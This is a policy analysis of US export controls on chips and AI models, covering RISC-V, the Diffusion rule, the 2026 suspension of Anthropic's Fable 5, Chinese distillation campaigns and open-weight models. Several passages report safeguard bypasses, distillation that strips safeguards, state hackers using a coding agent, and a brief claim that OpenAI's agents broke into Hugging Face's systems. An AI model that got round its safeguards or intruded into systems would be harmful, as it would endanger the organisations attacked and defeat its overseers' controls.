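In October, SpacemiT, a company in Hangzhou, announced the V100, a RISC-V server processor with 46 cores, six of them from the open XiangShan project. The XiangShan cores run at up to 2.1 gigahertz and the other forty, SpacemiT's own, at up to 2.4, according to ServerNews' *46 ядер RISC-V и 8 каналов DDR5* (2026). SPEC scores per gigahertz leave out clock speed, so a core that scores 15 points per gigahertz would score roughly 31 in total at 2.1 gigahertz and 51 at 3.4. The V100's individual cores are probably well behind the best that Arm, Intel or AMD sell.

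Results on real tasks are uneven. Huxiu reports that Chinese RISC-V processors encoded and decoded video at about 90% of the speed of x86 chips of the same generation and 96% of the speed of Arm chips. At encryption, they were 1.88 times as fast as x86 and 1.67 times as fast as Arm. Designers can speed up narrow tasks like these with special circuits, but databases are harder. The head of the Chinese database company Yashan said in October that its software now worked on RISC-V but still had a large performance gap where speed mattered most, according to *第六届RISC-V中国峰会* (2026), published by the Chinese financial site 东方财富网.

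Krste Asanović, the chief architect of RISC-V International, told the same summit that porting software to RISC-V was relatively easy, that tuning it to run fast came next, and that replacing other architectures in data centres would take a long time. His caution deserves some weight because he has every reason to promote RISC-V. A co-founder of SpacemiT doubted that replacing a well-functioning x86 or Arm system with RISC-V always made commercial sense, and saw better prospects in robots and AI devices, whose software is still unsettled. Chinese suppliers also keep adding private instructions, so programs written for one company's chip may not run properly on another's.

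RISC-V lets Chinese companies design CPUs without an instruction set licence from Arm or Intel, and no foreign government can take that away. It has only partly solved the problem of core design. Four years after Arm's refusal, China has several server cores of its own, but they still need years of tuning. The original barrier is easy to overstate, though. Huxiu reported that Chinese customers would be able to order Vera, Nvidia's new Arm-based server CPU, from August 2026 at the earliest, for more than $20,000 each. The United States has mostly not imposed controls on ordinary server CPUs, so RISC-V has so far served there as a safeguard in case it does.

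### Where the controls still held

RISC-V does not reduce Chinese firms' dependence on foreign chip design software. In May 2025 the Commerce Department told Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens that they needed licences to sell this software to China, and it withdrew the requirement in early July as part of a trade truce. During those weeks, Chinese firms designing RISC-V chips were as exposed as those designing Arm chips. China has its own software suppliers, but their tools are not yet as good for the most advanced work.

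Controls on manufacturing are the hardest to get around. Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, presented a server with a 64-core RISC-V processor at the October summit, and it needed nobody's permission to use the instruction set. But according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar* (2026), Huawei used Sophgo as a front to obtain millions of dies, the bare pieces of silicon, from TSMC in 2023 and 2024 for its Ascend AI chips. Sophgo denied in 2024 that it had any business relationship with Huawei. If the committee is right, Huawei had to deceive TSMC to get its chips made, and no open specification could have removed that need.

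The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has since tightened this layer again. Since January 2025, a foundry has had to presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled AI chip unless it can show otherwise. According to the law firm ArentFox Schiff, a designer whose ultimate parent is in China cannot qualify as "authorized", one of the statuses that lift the presumption. The BIS interim rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November 2026, left such designers with fewer ways to overcome it. A foundry's options for overcoming the presumption now depend on where the designer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

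TSMC reportedly paused shipments to Chinese designers whose chips use its 16 and 14 nanometre processes, which are about a decade old (Morales, *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*, 2026). The pause threatened chips for phones, televisions and cars, not only AI chips, because a foundry can no longer rely on the customer's specifications to judge how powerful a chip is. Caixin reported that several Chinese designers of AI chips had still been using Samsung and TSMC until then, and expected China's own foundries to gain business from the rule (*美国新规收紧中国芯片企业海外代工渠道 影响何如？*, 2026). The presumption applies whatever instruction set a chip uses, so a Chinese RISC-V processor of that generation faces the same obstacle at TSMC as an Arm one.

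Chinese factories can make many of these chips, but capacity is short. 冀 mentions companies that had delivered only 20,000 or 30,000 units of 60,000 ordered. The article attributes the delays to foundries giving priority to their largest customers, so American rules are only part of the problem.

The published figures for the new RISC-V products suggest that the instruction set has little effect on AI computing power. BIS measures AI chips by "total processing performance", which is roughly the number of operations a chip performs each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. One main threshold is 4,800. The LX500, a Chinese RISC-V server chip with a built-in AI unit, performs 75 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives 75 × 8 = 600. Sophgo's whole server performs 1,000 trillion, which gives 8,000. A single Nvidia H100, announced in 2022, reaches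 nearly 16,000. Huawei's Ascend chips are far more powerful than the LX500, but that is because of Huawei's own architecture and advanced manufacturing.

In December 2024, BIS extended its controls to high-bandwidth memory, the stacked chips that feed data to powerful AI processors. The restriction hardly affects the V100, which uses ordinary server memory, but it seriously constrains anyone building a rival to Nvidia's chips.

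This makes RISC-V a limited guide to AI models. A Chinese designer who downloads the specification still has to design and manufacture a chip, while a downloaded model is already trained. The layers that held back RISC-V designers would therefore do less to hold back someone who downloads a published model.

### Huawei without Google

Huawei's phones ran on Android. Google publishes the basic operating system as the Android Open Source Project, which anyone may copy and change. Google's app store, maps, email and the services that many apps use for notifications or location are proprietary, and phone makers need a contract with Google to install them. When Commerce listed Huawei, Google could no longer supply this proprietary software for new phones without a licence, though a temporary licence let it keep supporting existing phones until August 2020. Huawei kept using the open-source code,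 which was outside the EAR because it was published.

Losing Google's services did little harm to Huawei in China, where they were already unavailable and Huawei had its own app store, but the harm abroad was severe. Customers in Europe had little use for a phone on which their usual apps were missing or worked badly. According to the research firm IDC, Huawei's worldwide shipments fell from about 240 million phones in 2019 to 189 million in 2020, a year in which the pandemic also reduced sales.

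Huawei's phone shipments collapsed only after September 2020, when a new US rule stopped foundries that used American equipment from making chips for the company. In November it also sold Honor, its cheaper phone brand. Analysts put its 2021 shipments at around 35 million. It is hard to say how much each of these contributed to the fall, but open software could not make up for the missing chips. Huawei returned to the top end of the market only in August 2023, with a phone whose main processor was made by SMIC, China's largest foundry.

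Meanwhile Huawei was replacing Android. It announced HarmonyOS in August 2019 and put it on phones in 2021, at first keeping enough Android code for Android apps to run. The version released in October 2024 dropped that code, so developers have to write separate apps for it. A year later, Huawei counted more than 20 million devices running this version. Huawei also gave the basic parts of HarmonyOS to a Chinese open-source foundation, and 东方财富网 reports that the Harmony community has now certified 37 RISC-V chips. Some Chinese devices can therefore run on an instruction set and an operating system that no American company can withhold.

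Android's public code mainly helped Huawei by keeping its phones working for the five years it needed to write a replacement and persuade Chinese developers to support it. Huawei was right not to depend on the code indefinitely, because Google decides what to publish. In March 2025, Google moved all Android development to its private branch. It now releases the source code only once a version is finished, so companies that rely on future releases have to wait.

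## Why have closed AI models been licensed for export while open ones were exempt?

The US government has twice required licences for exporting AI models themselves, first in a general rule in January 2025 and then in a letter to Anthropic in June 2026. Both covered only closed models. The rule exempted open models partly because the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) already excluded published software, and partly because officials thought open models were weaker than closed ones and did more good than harm. The letter worked because Anthropic was still running the models on its own servers and could switch them off.

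### What the Diffusion rule controlled

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) took effect on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. Most of it extended the controls on advanced chips to the whole world. It also created ECCN 4E091, an export control category for the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 or more operations.

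The count included the initial training and any later fine-tuning, but not collecting data. BIS illustrated it using a network with a single layer of N weights. Running one training example through the network takes 2N operations, and working out how to adjust the weights takes another 4N, so training on D examples takes 6ND operations. By this formula, a model with a trillion weights that used all of them on every example would reach 10^26 operations after about 17 trillion examples.

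BIS also anticipated distillation. If more than a tenth of the training used unpublished data that another model had generated, the developer had to count the operations spent generating that data and, unless the other model's weights were public, the operations spent training that model. A company therefore could not avoid the category by distilling a huge closed model into a smaller one, but it could train on an open model's output without counting that model's training.

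Sending 4E091 weights to any country required a licence, and BIS would normally refuse one unless the destination was among 18 favoured places, including Japan, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Companies headquartered in those places or in the United States that met security requirements could use a licence exception to keep weights in most other countries. For example, an American company could store its model in its own data centre in Brazil, but BIS would probably have refused a licence to transfer the weights to a Brazilian company. The category also covered closed models that foreign developers trained abroad on chips subject to the EAR.

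The rule put no new limits on using a model through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to the model. BIS considered this an advantage because foreigners could use the most advanced models while the weights stayed in secure places.

### A threshold that open models could raise

Two notes in the regulation exempted models from the category. The first covered any model whose weights had been published. The second covered closed models trained with less computing power than it would take to match the best published model. BIS reasoned that nobody would have reason to steal the weights of a closed model when a better one was free to download.

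Suppose that matching the best published model takes 3×10^26 operations. A closed model trained with 2×10^26 would need no licence, even though it exceeds the basic threshold of 10^26, but a closed model trained with 4×10^26 would need one. If another developer then published a model that took 5×10^26 to match, the second closed model would also become exempt, without any change to the rule. BIS had ruled out letting the threshold fall as training methods improved.

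Officials would have had to estimate this figure from benchmark scores and the most efficient published training methods, so it could have differed from what the open model's developer actually used.

The regulation also exempted models that companies fine-tuned from an open model and kept secret, unless the additional training took more than 2.5×10^25 operations or 25% of the moving threshold, whichever was higher. In the example, 25% of 3×10^26 is 7.5×10^25, so a company could add that much training without a licence. This is seven and a half times the amount at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

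The moving threshold had a weakness because it compared closed models by the computing power used to train them rather than by their capability. BIS noted that closed developers had private techniques for getting more capability from the same computing power. A closed model trained with 2×10^26 operations could therefore be better than the best open model and still be exempt.

### The agency's reasons

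The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set its threshold at 10^26 training operations because the weights of smaller models were already stored around the world and foreign developers offered similar models, so controlling them would achieve nothing. Government experts expected the next generation of models to make it much easier for people to threaten national security. BIS feared, for example, that a terrorist group with a model's weights could permanently use all of the model's capabilities, since weights are easy to copy and leaks are hard to contain.

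This fear applies even more strongly to publication, which gives everyone the weights on purpose. BIS answered that no open model was known to have been trained with more than 10^26 operations, and that the best open models were less powerful than the best closed ones. It also said that small research groups could study the safety of open models, small companies could build products such as translation software, and governments could test the models. BIS concluded that these benefits outweighed the risks "for now", and promised to keep watching.

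That conclusion depended on how far open models lagged behind closed ones, but BIS did not say how capable an open model would have to become before the exemption ended. Keeping a closed model from a foreign army achieves little if the army can download an equally capable open one, so the rule would have freed more closed models from control as open models improved. That would have been the only automatic effect even if a developer had published a dangerously capable model.

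### The rescission, and the powers that remained

Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule, which it said had "stifled American innovation", according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the step as a policy of not enforcing the rule. Either way, no company ever had to comply with 4E091.

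The government kept two powers that did not depend on the category. The Export Control Reform Act lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. BIS can also send a company an "is informed" letter requiring a licence for particular exports. These letters take effect at once, without public notice or comment, and BIS had already used them to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

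### Eighteen days in June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos model with safeguards against use in hacking. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company an "is informed" letter requiring a licence to export Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any country, or to release either model to a foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees. According to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (Reuters, in Dawn, 2026), Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models. He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for breaches.

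The immediate cause was a technique for bypassing Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had demonstrated the technique, that it could make a cyberweapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. But in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it had seen the technique find only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without any bypass. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic. The government did not publish its evidence, so outsiders could not check which account was right.

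A cloud service cannot easily enforce a rule about nationality. Customers typically register with an email address, and the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, points out that they can disguise their location with cheap software. An American could also pass the model's answers to a foreigner. Anthropic therefore switched off both models for everyone within hours.

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter allowing a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The permission extended to foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic, Reddie (2026) reported. Anthropic described the recipients as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5, the version for the general public, remained unavailable.

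Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, in a letter quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic had restored global access to Fable 5 by 1 July (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). In July, the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the controls and were not legally required to (S&P Global, 2026).

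The government also influenced releases without requiring a licence. It asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at first, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick's letter treated a foreigner's use of a model as an export of the model. Legal commentators doubted this, because a user sends a question and receives an answer, and the weights stay on the company's servers.

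In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) distinguishes controls on a model's weights, on its answers and on any access to the running model. The weights fit export law best because they are the technology itself. But a control on weights alone would affect foreign employees who handle them, but not ordinary customers.

The models' answers are a more promising legal basis for the government. The EAR define "technology" as information necessary for developing, producing or using an item. If a model explained how to build a controlled hacking tool, its answer might be controlled technology. The Harvard Law Review objects that the letter imposed a licence requirement on the models without mentioning particular answers or the controlled items they might help someone build.

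Access is the broadest basis and the hardest to defend. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using software remotely is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. In a 2016 rule, it added that merely being able to see a technology does not count as a release of it. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS authority over remote access. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS currently lacks this authority, although legislators sometimes pass a law simply to remove doubt.

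The government could reply that a rival with access to a model can use distillation to copy much of its capability. The Harvard essay compares this to reconstructing source code from object code. Engineers can do that with great effort, yet showing object code to a foreigner in the United States does not count as an export.

The essay also suggests that Anthropic could have relied on the published exclusion. Since Anthropic never released the weights, this argument works only if using a service counts as receiving the model, but Commerce's case depended on the same assumption. If every Fable 5 customer received the model, then Anthropic had arguably made it available to the public, and the model would be outside the EAR. Commerce could have answered that Anthropic limited what customers could do with the model. The argument would also be weaker for Mythos, which Anthropic had held back from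 wide release.

The letter's scope was also a problem, because one of the provisions Lutnick cited covers military intelligence users in particular countries, but he applied the licence requirement to foreign persons everywhere. Mayer Brown found that the reported hacking abilities gave the concern some factual basis, but that the worldwide scope was unprecedented.

Some lawyers were more sympathetic to the government. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless sets out the argument that export law has always covered intangible technology, and that officials who fear a dangerous release should stop it first and settle the technical dispute later. That is a good reason to act quickly, but it does not show that using a model is an export.

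Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the directive. The suit was still pending when Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later. If courts accept the theory behind the letter, closed developers could need licences for their foreign customers as well as for transfers of weights, while developers who publish their weights would still not need any.

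### Should the rules treat them differently?

The best argument for exempting open models is that a licence works only where someone can enforce it. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, so export controls have to act at the right chokepoints. Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 worldwide in an evening only because it had not published the weights. Just Security adds that export controls on open models would do little about people who misuse them inside the United States.

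However, a government could still require a licence for publication, because a developer controls its weights until it publishes them. The Diffusion rule did not require one, so an American company could have published a model of any size. Licensing publication would be legally harder than licensing a private transfer. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, and recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing regime. A licence requirement would also not bind a foreign developer who publishes from abroad.

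The main objection to the exemption is that it rewards publishing. Under 4E091, a company that could not get a licence to send its weights to one Brazilian customer could lawfully have posted them for everyone, including the Chinese army. Few companies would have published their weights for this reason, because most closed developers make money by selling access to the model. The incentive is probably stronger for developers who already publish their models, since the exemption spared them the licensing requirements that their closed competitors faced.

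Customers also have an incentive to use open models. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access in June without warning and had no remedy under their contracts. They recommend that such countries negotiate guarantees of access and keep open-weight models as a backup. The two models were unavailable for eighteen days, which was perhaps too short for many customers to switch but gave them a reason to prepare. Chinese companies such as Moonshot AI and Alibaba now lead in open-weight models, and Moonshot announced Kimi K3 about two weeks after Fable 5 returned. American controls on closed models may therefore push allies towards Chinese open-weight ones.

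Such a shift would also make misuse harder to detect. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its coding agent to try to break into about thirty organisations. The company could notice this because the agent ran on its service. For Fable 5, it kept customers' data for 30 days to study attempts to get around the safeguards. A developer cannot monitor use or keep data in this way when attackers run a model on their own machines.

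A proposal published by Tech Policy Press avoids some of these problems. It opposes banning open models, but would require both open and closed developers to reduce significant and foreseeable risks to acceptable levels. Open developers would have to do most of this work before release, while they still control the weights.

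## What do open weights give to those whom controls are meant to stop?

Someone who cannot lawfully buy advanced chips or open an account with an American AI company can still download an open-weight model. They avoid the training run, but they still need hardware to run the model, and they do not learn how to build its successor.

### The training run that a download spares

Suppose a developer trains a model with 5×10^25 operations, five times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform nearly 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, but chips in a large training run spend much of their time waiting for data, so 4×10^14 useful operations a second is a reasonable assumption. At that rate, training would take about 1.45 million chip-days, or about 145 days on ten thousand chips.

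Hyperstack, a cloud company, tested Kimi K3 on 32 rented H100s at a spot price of $64 an hour, or $2 per chip-hour. At that price, the training run in the example would cost about $70 million. Downloading the model would save more than that, because developers also pay for data, staff, experiments and failed runs. The 32 chips that were enough to run K3 would need about 124 years to do that training. A download therefore helps most where an actor can get a few dozen advanced chips but not ten thousand.

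Open weights help less with large-scale use. K3 uses only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights for each token, a word or piece of a word. At two operations per weight, that is about 2×10^11 operations per token, so 5×10^25 operations would process roughly 240 trillion tokens. A national service with 100 million users, each using 10,000 tokens a day, would reach that total in about eight months, and sooner in practice, because chips usually run models less efficiently than they train them. A government planning such a service would still need many chips, which export controls could still restrict.

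### What the recipient still needs

K3's file is 1.56 terabytes, and the chips that run the model have to hold all of it in their fast memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so twenty of them would have almost no memory left for computation after loading the weights. The number of chips must also divide evenly into certain dimensions of the model, and Hyperstack found that the only workable arrangement used 32 chips.

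Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on 64 or more accelerators (AI chips), according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. The recommendation is for efficiency, because chips waste less time when many of them share very fast connections. vLLM's *Kimi K3* (2026), a guide from an open-source project for running models, suggests two servers with Nvidia's newer H200 chips, which normally means sixteen chips. An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* thought running K3 well takes an Nvidia rack costing $4 million to $6 million. Even Hyperstack's cheaper arrangement would cost about $560,000 a year if run continuously. An army or a large company can easily pay that, and a well-funded criminal group perhaps could, but hardly any individual can.

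The need for hardware also leaves outside governments some leverage, because they can make a country's choice of chips embarrassing even when they can do nothing about the weights. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) recounts that in 2025 Malaysia announced a "sovereign" AI system that ran DeepSeek's model on Huawei chips, then retracted the announcement within a day under American pressure.

The skill to run a model is easier to find. K3's design breaks many assumptions built into existing software, yet the open-source tools SGLang and Miles supported it on the day Moonshot released the weights. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) describes how engineers prepared this support with Moonshot and Nvidia. Anyone who downloads K3 can use their work for free.

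Having K3's weights does not make it easy to train a comparable model. Moonshot describes K3's design in a public report, but NVIDIA lists the size of the training data and the methods of collecting and labelling it as undisclosed. Without that information, even someone who fine-tunes K3 cannot easily correct a flaw that came from the data.

The recipient also has to wait for the developer to release the next version. Sharma argues that this makes countries that adopt Chinese models dependent, since their existing copies keep working but gradually fall behind. Woodward and Rogoyski reach a similar conclusion from training costs. Most states can run advanced models on their own machines, but the cost of training the leading ones grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year, and two countries control about 90% of the computing power. If a developer stops publishing its models, foreign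 users therefore keep the ones they have but get no new ones from it.

### Barred users and barred sellers

The best-known military case involves Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models. Reuters reported in November 2024 that six Chinese researchers, some from institutes under the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science, had used an early Llama model with 13 billion weights to build a tool called ChatBIT. They fine-tuned it on about 100,000 records of military dialogue to answer questions and help process intelligence. Meta said the researchers had no authorisation and the model was outdated.

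ChatBIT shows that a military laboratory could take a published American model and adapt it without asking anyone. It is poor evidence of a military gain, because the researchers described a tool in a paper and nobody has shown that the army used it in operations. By 2024 they could also have started from a Chinese model of similar quality, such as Alibaba's Qwen, so losing access to Llama at that point would have made little difference to them.

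A more ordinary example is the Russian bank Tinkoff, which the US Treasury sanctioned in 2023. The bank, since renamed T-Bank, later published language models called T-lite and T-pro, which it says it built on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Sanctions on a bank mainly stop others from paying it or trading with it, and a free download involves neither. American export law could not have stopped the download either, because a Chinese company had published the weights.

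Z.ai shows how open weights help a restricted seller distribute its models. The Commerce Department put the company, then known as Zhipu, on the Entity List in January 2025, saying that its AI research was helping to modernise China's armed forces. The listing does not stop anyone from using the models Z.ai gives away, and developers in many countries have since downloaded its GLM models. Zixuan Li, the company's director of product, told the newsletter ChinaTalk that it was "necessary to be open right now for people to use our models".

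One of those users was Hugging Face, the American company that runs the main website for sharing open models. After OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026, Hugging Face wanted to analyse the attack with leading American models, but their safeguards blocked requests that contained real attack commands. According to *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026), it instead ran Z.ai's GLM 5.2 on its own hardware and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than days. The listing had not prevented Z.ai from gaining an American user, though the free download earned it no money.

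### How distillation turns a closed model's abilities into open weights

To distil a strong "teacher" model, a developer collects its answers to many prompts, then trains a "student" model to produce similar ones. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. An outsider sees only the text that the teacher returns, so the most valuable text sets out the reasoning behind an answer, because the student can then learn the intermediate steps. The outsider can also have the teacher mark the student's attempts and train the student on the marks.

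A laboratory in a country that a closed model's developer refuses to serve can still get the model's answers through resellers or false accounts. If it trains a model on those answers and publishes the weights, people who could never have opened an account can download part of the closed model's ability. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) argues that models made this way are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards.

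It is harder to say how much ability passes to the student. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that, in the company's own experiments, distillation could help a model towards dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the collected exchanges contained little about those subjects. Anthropic did not publish the size of the effect. In an April cable quoted by Chiacu for Reuters, the State Department said that distilled models seem comparable on select benchmarks but do not match the original's full performance. Both claims could be true, because a student may improve a lot and remain well short of its teacher.

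Export controls do not cover this kind of unauthorised distillation, as Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Fortune*. A company can still sue for breach of its terms, and prosecutors can pursue the use of stolen payment cards, but neither remedy works well against a laboratory in another country.

### The accusations and the replies

Anthropic does not sell Claude, its family of models, in China. In February 2026 it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Euronext reported that Anthropic accused Alibaba of a larger campaign in a June letter to two senators. Anthropic's September report gave higher figures and named more companies. The table lists its main counts of exchanges.

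| Company | February 2026 | Later in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no figure |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million from May to July |
| Alibaba | not accused | over 28.8 million from 22 April to 5 June; over 151 million from May to July |
| Z.ai | not accused | over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |

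The totals cover different periods, so ranking the companies by them is misleading. DeepSeek's July figure works out to roughly 860,000 exchanges a day, more than three times Moonshot's average. The two Alibaba figures overlap, but the September count includes at least 122 million exchanges that the June letter did not. Either the traffic grew after Anthropic complained or Anthropic later identified exchanges it had missed.

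Anthropic alleges that, besides collecting training data from Claude, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed it some of their own customers' requests and presented its answers as their own models' work. One request, to analyse surveillance footage of a particular person, came from a user whom Anthropic judged likely to have links to the Chinese army. Another came from someone working with data from an agency associated with Russia's defence ministry. If Anthropic is right, people it had barred were getting answers from a closed American model without anyone publishing its weights.

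American officials have made similar claims. On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named six companies: the five in the table and StepFun. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the agencies called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies build models. The agencies said the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns, but did not say that it had directed them. They also said that DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost figure left out the cost of data it had taken from American models.

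On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House's head of science and technology policy, said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3. He also said that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips and had used such chips in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". American rules already required a licence to supply these chips to a Chinese-owned company abroad, but were less clear about renting time on another company's servers. A Commerce Department spokesperson said that officials were formally investigating the use of Nvidia's chips by Chinese firms such as Moonshot, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump administration under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge* (2026).

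Reuters' *China accuses US of 'AI hegemonism', threatens countermeasures over potential probes* (2026) reported that Moonshot had told a Chinese newspaper K3's gains came from original changes to its architecture. China's commerce ministry replied on 27 July, after American officials had threatened sanctions. In its *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), the spokesperson said the accusations lacked evidence and pointed to how soon the Chinese models had appeared after the leading American ones.

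The ministry also accused many American companies of distilling Chinese models, but named none of them. Even if it is right, the two practices may differ legally, because DeepSeek's terms for its R1 model expressly allowed others to distil it, while Anthropic's terms forbid competitors to train on Claude's answers. The ministry's two defences also fit together awkwardly, since it denied that Chinese companies depend on distillation while arguing that American companies do it too.

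### What the public can check

Anthropic says it traced the February campaigns through internet addresses, account details and, for Moonshot, request data that matched the public profiles of senior staff. In some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own services. These are sensible ways to identify a customer, but Anthropic has not published the underlying logs. It also has a commercial interest in portraying its Chinese competitors as imitators. The government's advisory adds weight because three agencies signed it, though it may rely partly on data from the same American companies.

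The claim about K3 and Fable has the weakest public support. Because of the June suspension, Fable 5 was available for only about eighteen days before Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July. That is far too little time to train a model of K3's size from scratch, though Moonshot could have used Fable's answers in the last stages of training.

Anthropic's September report does not describe this, however. It says that the campaigns it traced to Chinese laboratories targeted Anthropic's Opus models. The only attempt on Fable it describes came from Z.ai, which gave up because of the model's safeguards and switched to other models. Kratsios may have had information that Anthropic lacked or did not publish. So far, the public evidence that Moonshot distilled Claude is much stronger than the evidence that it distilled Fable specifically. The claim about chips in Thailand rests only on an official's statement.

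### How much do Chinese laboratories owe to openness?

Distilling Claude or GPT does not depend on open weights, because these models are closed. Openness matters afterwards, when a laboratory publishes the model it trained on their outputs. Chinese laboratories have benefited less from open weights than from distillation, and mostly in earlier years. In 2023, for example, the Chinese start-up 01.AI based its Yi model on Llama's architecture, although it trained the weights itself. Chinese companies now publish the leading open-weight models, so they have little reason to download American ones.

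The developers whom controls are meant to stop have gained more from published research than from open weights. Part of Moonshot's K3 model uses a memory-saving technique that DeepSeek published in 2024. Moonshot trained K3 with a modified version of Muon, a training method that Keller Jordan and other researchers published the same year. Export law does not restrict such papers, and American laboratories can read Chinese papers just as freely.

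Some of the progress is clearly the laboratories' own. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* reports that the new design has about 2.5 times the overall scaling efficiency of the company's previous generation. If that is right, 5×10^25 operations would achieve what used to take 1.25×10^26, so better design partly makes up for a shortage of chips. The figure is Moonshot's own, but the architecture was unusual enough that LMSYS's engineers had to rework their software. Moonshot could not have learned that architecture from Claude's answers, which do not reveal how Anthropic built the model.

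The laboratories also have many researchers to draw on. In a sample of authors at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, the Carnegie Endowment found that 41% worked in China and 34% in the United States, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). This is a rough measure because it covers only one conference and includes academics as well as AI company staff.

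Laboratories still need chips, however they obtain them, and nobody could have trained K3 without a large cluster. Moonshot ran some of its tests on the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to comply with American limits, but this does not show which chips it used for training. Anthropic argues that the controls still slow large-scale distillation because it also needs advanced chips. That is plausible, though turning a few million answers into training data takes much less computing power than training a large model from scratch.

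Distillation probably helps most in the later stages of training, when a model learns to write code, use tools and carry out long tasks. Anthropic says the distillation campaigns targeted these skills. The agencies' advisory accuses Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models. By comparison, Moonshot trained its earlier K2 model on 15.5 trillion tokens before fine-tuning it. Billions of tokens are too few to supply a model's general knowledge, but a few billion well-chosen ones could considerably improve its skills.

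The agencies' description of distillation as the core of Chinese development seems too strong. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote that distillation could not explain away K3's performance, even though the opposite conclusion would benefit OpenAI. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about open models, also thinks that people overstate its effect and that it matters less as training methods change. But Just Security points out that several American developers have separately reported large-scale extraction, which makes it hard to credit engineering alone for China's efficiency gains. None of these reports measures how much worse the Chinese models would have been without distillation.

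Anthropic's new safeguards may provide a better test. According to EconoTimes, the company said in October that early results showed the safeguards cutting the data distillers could collect by 90% to 99%. If the agencies are right, Chinese models should begin to fall further behind on the skills the campaigns targeted, whereas Ball and Lambert's view implies that the safeguards should make little difference. The result may still be hard to interpret, because a laboratory that Anthropic shuts out can turn to another American company's model, as Z.ai reportedly did.

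## How capable are open-weight models of causing serious harm?

By late 2026, anyone with enough hardware could download and run a model that finds security flaws, writes working attacks on some of them and occasionally breaks into a small, poorly defended network on its own. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about three to seven months, depending on what testers measure and when. There is much less evidence on biological weapons. The best-documented misuse so far involves sexual images.

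### The capability gap

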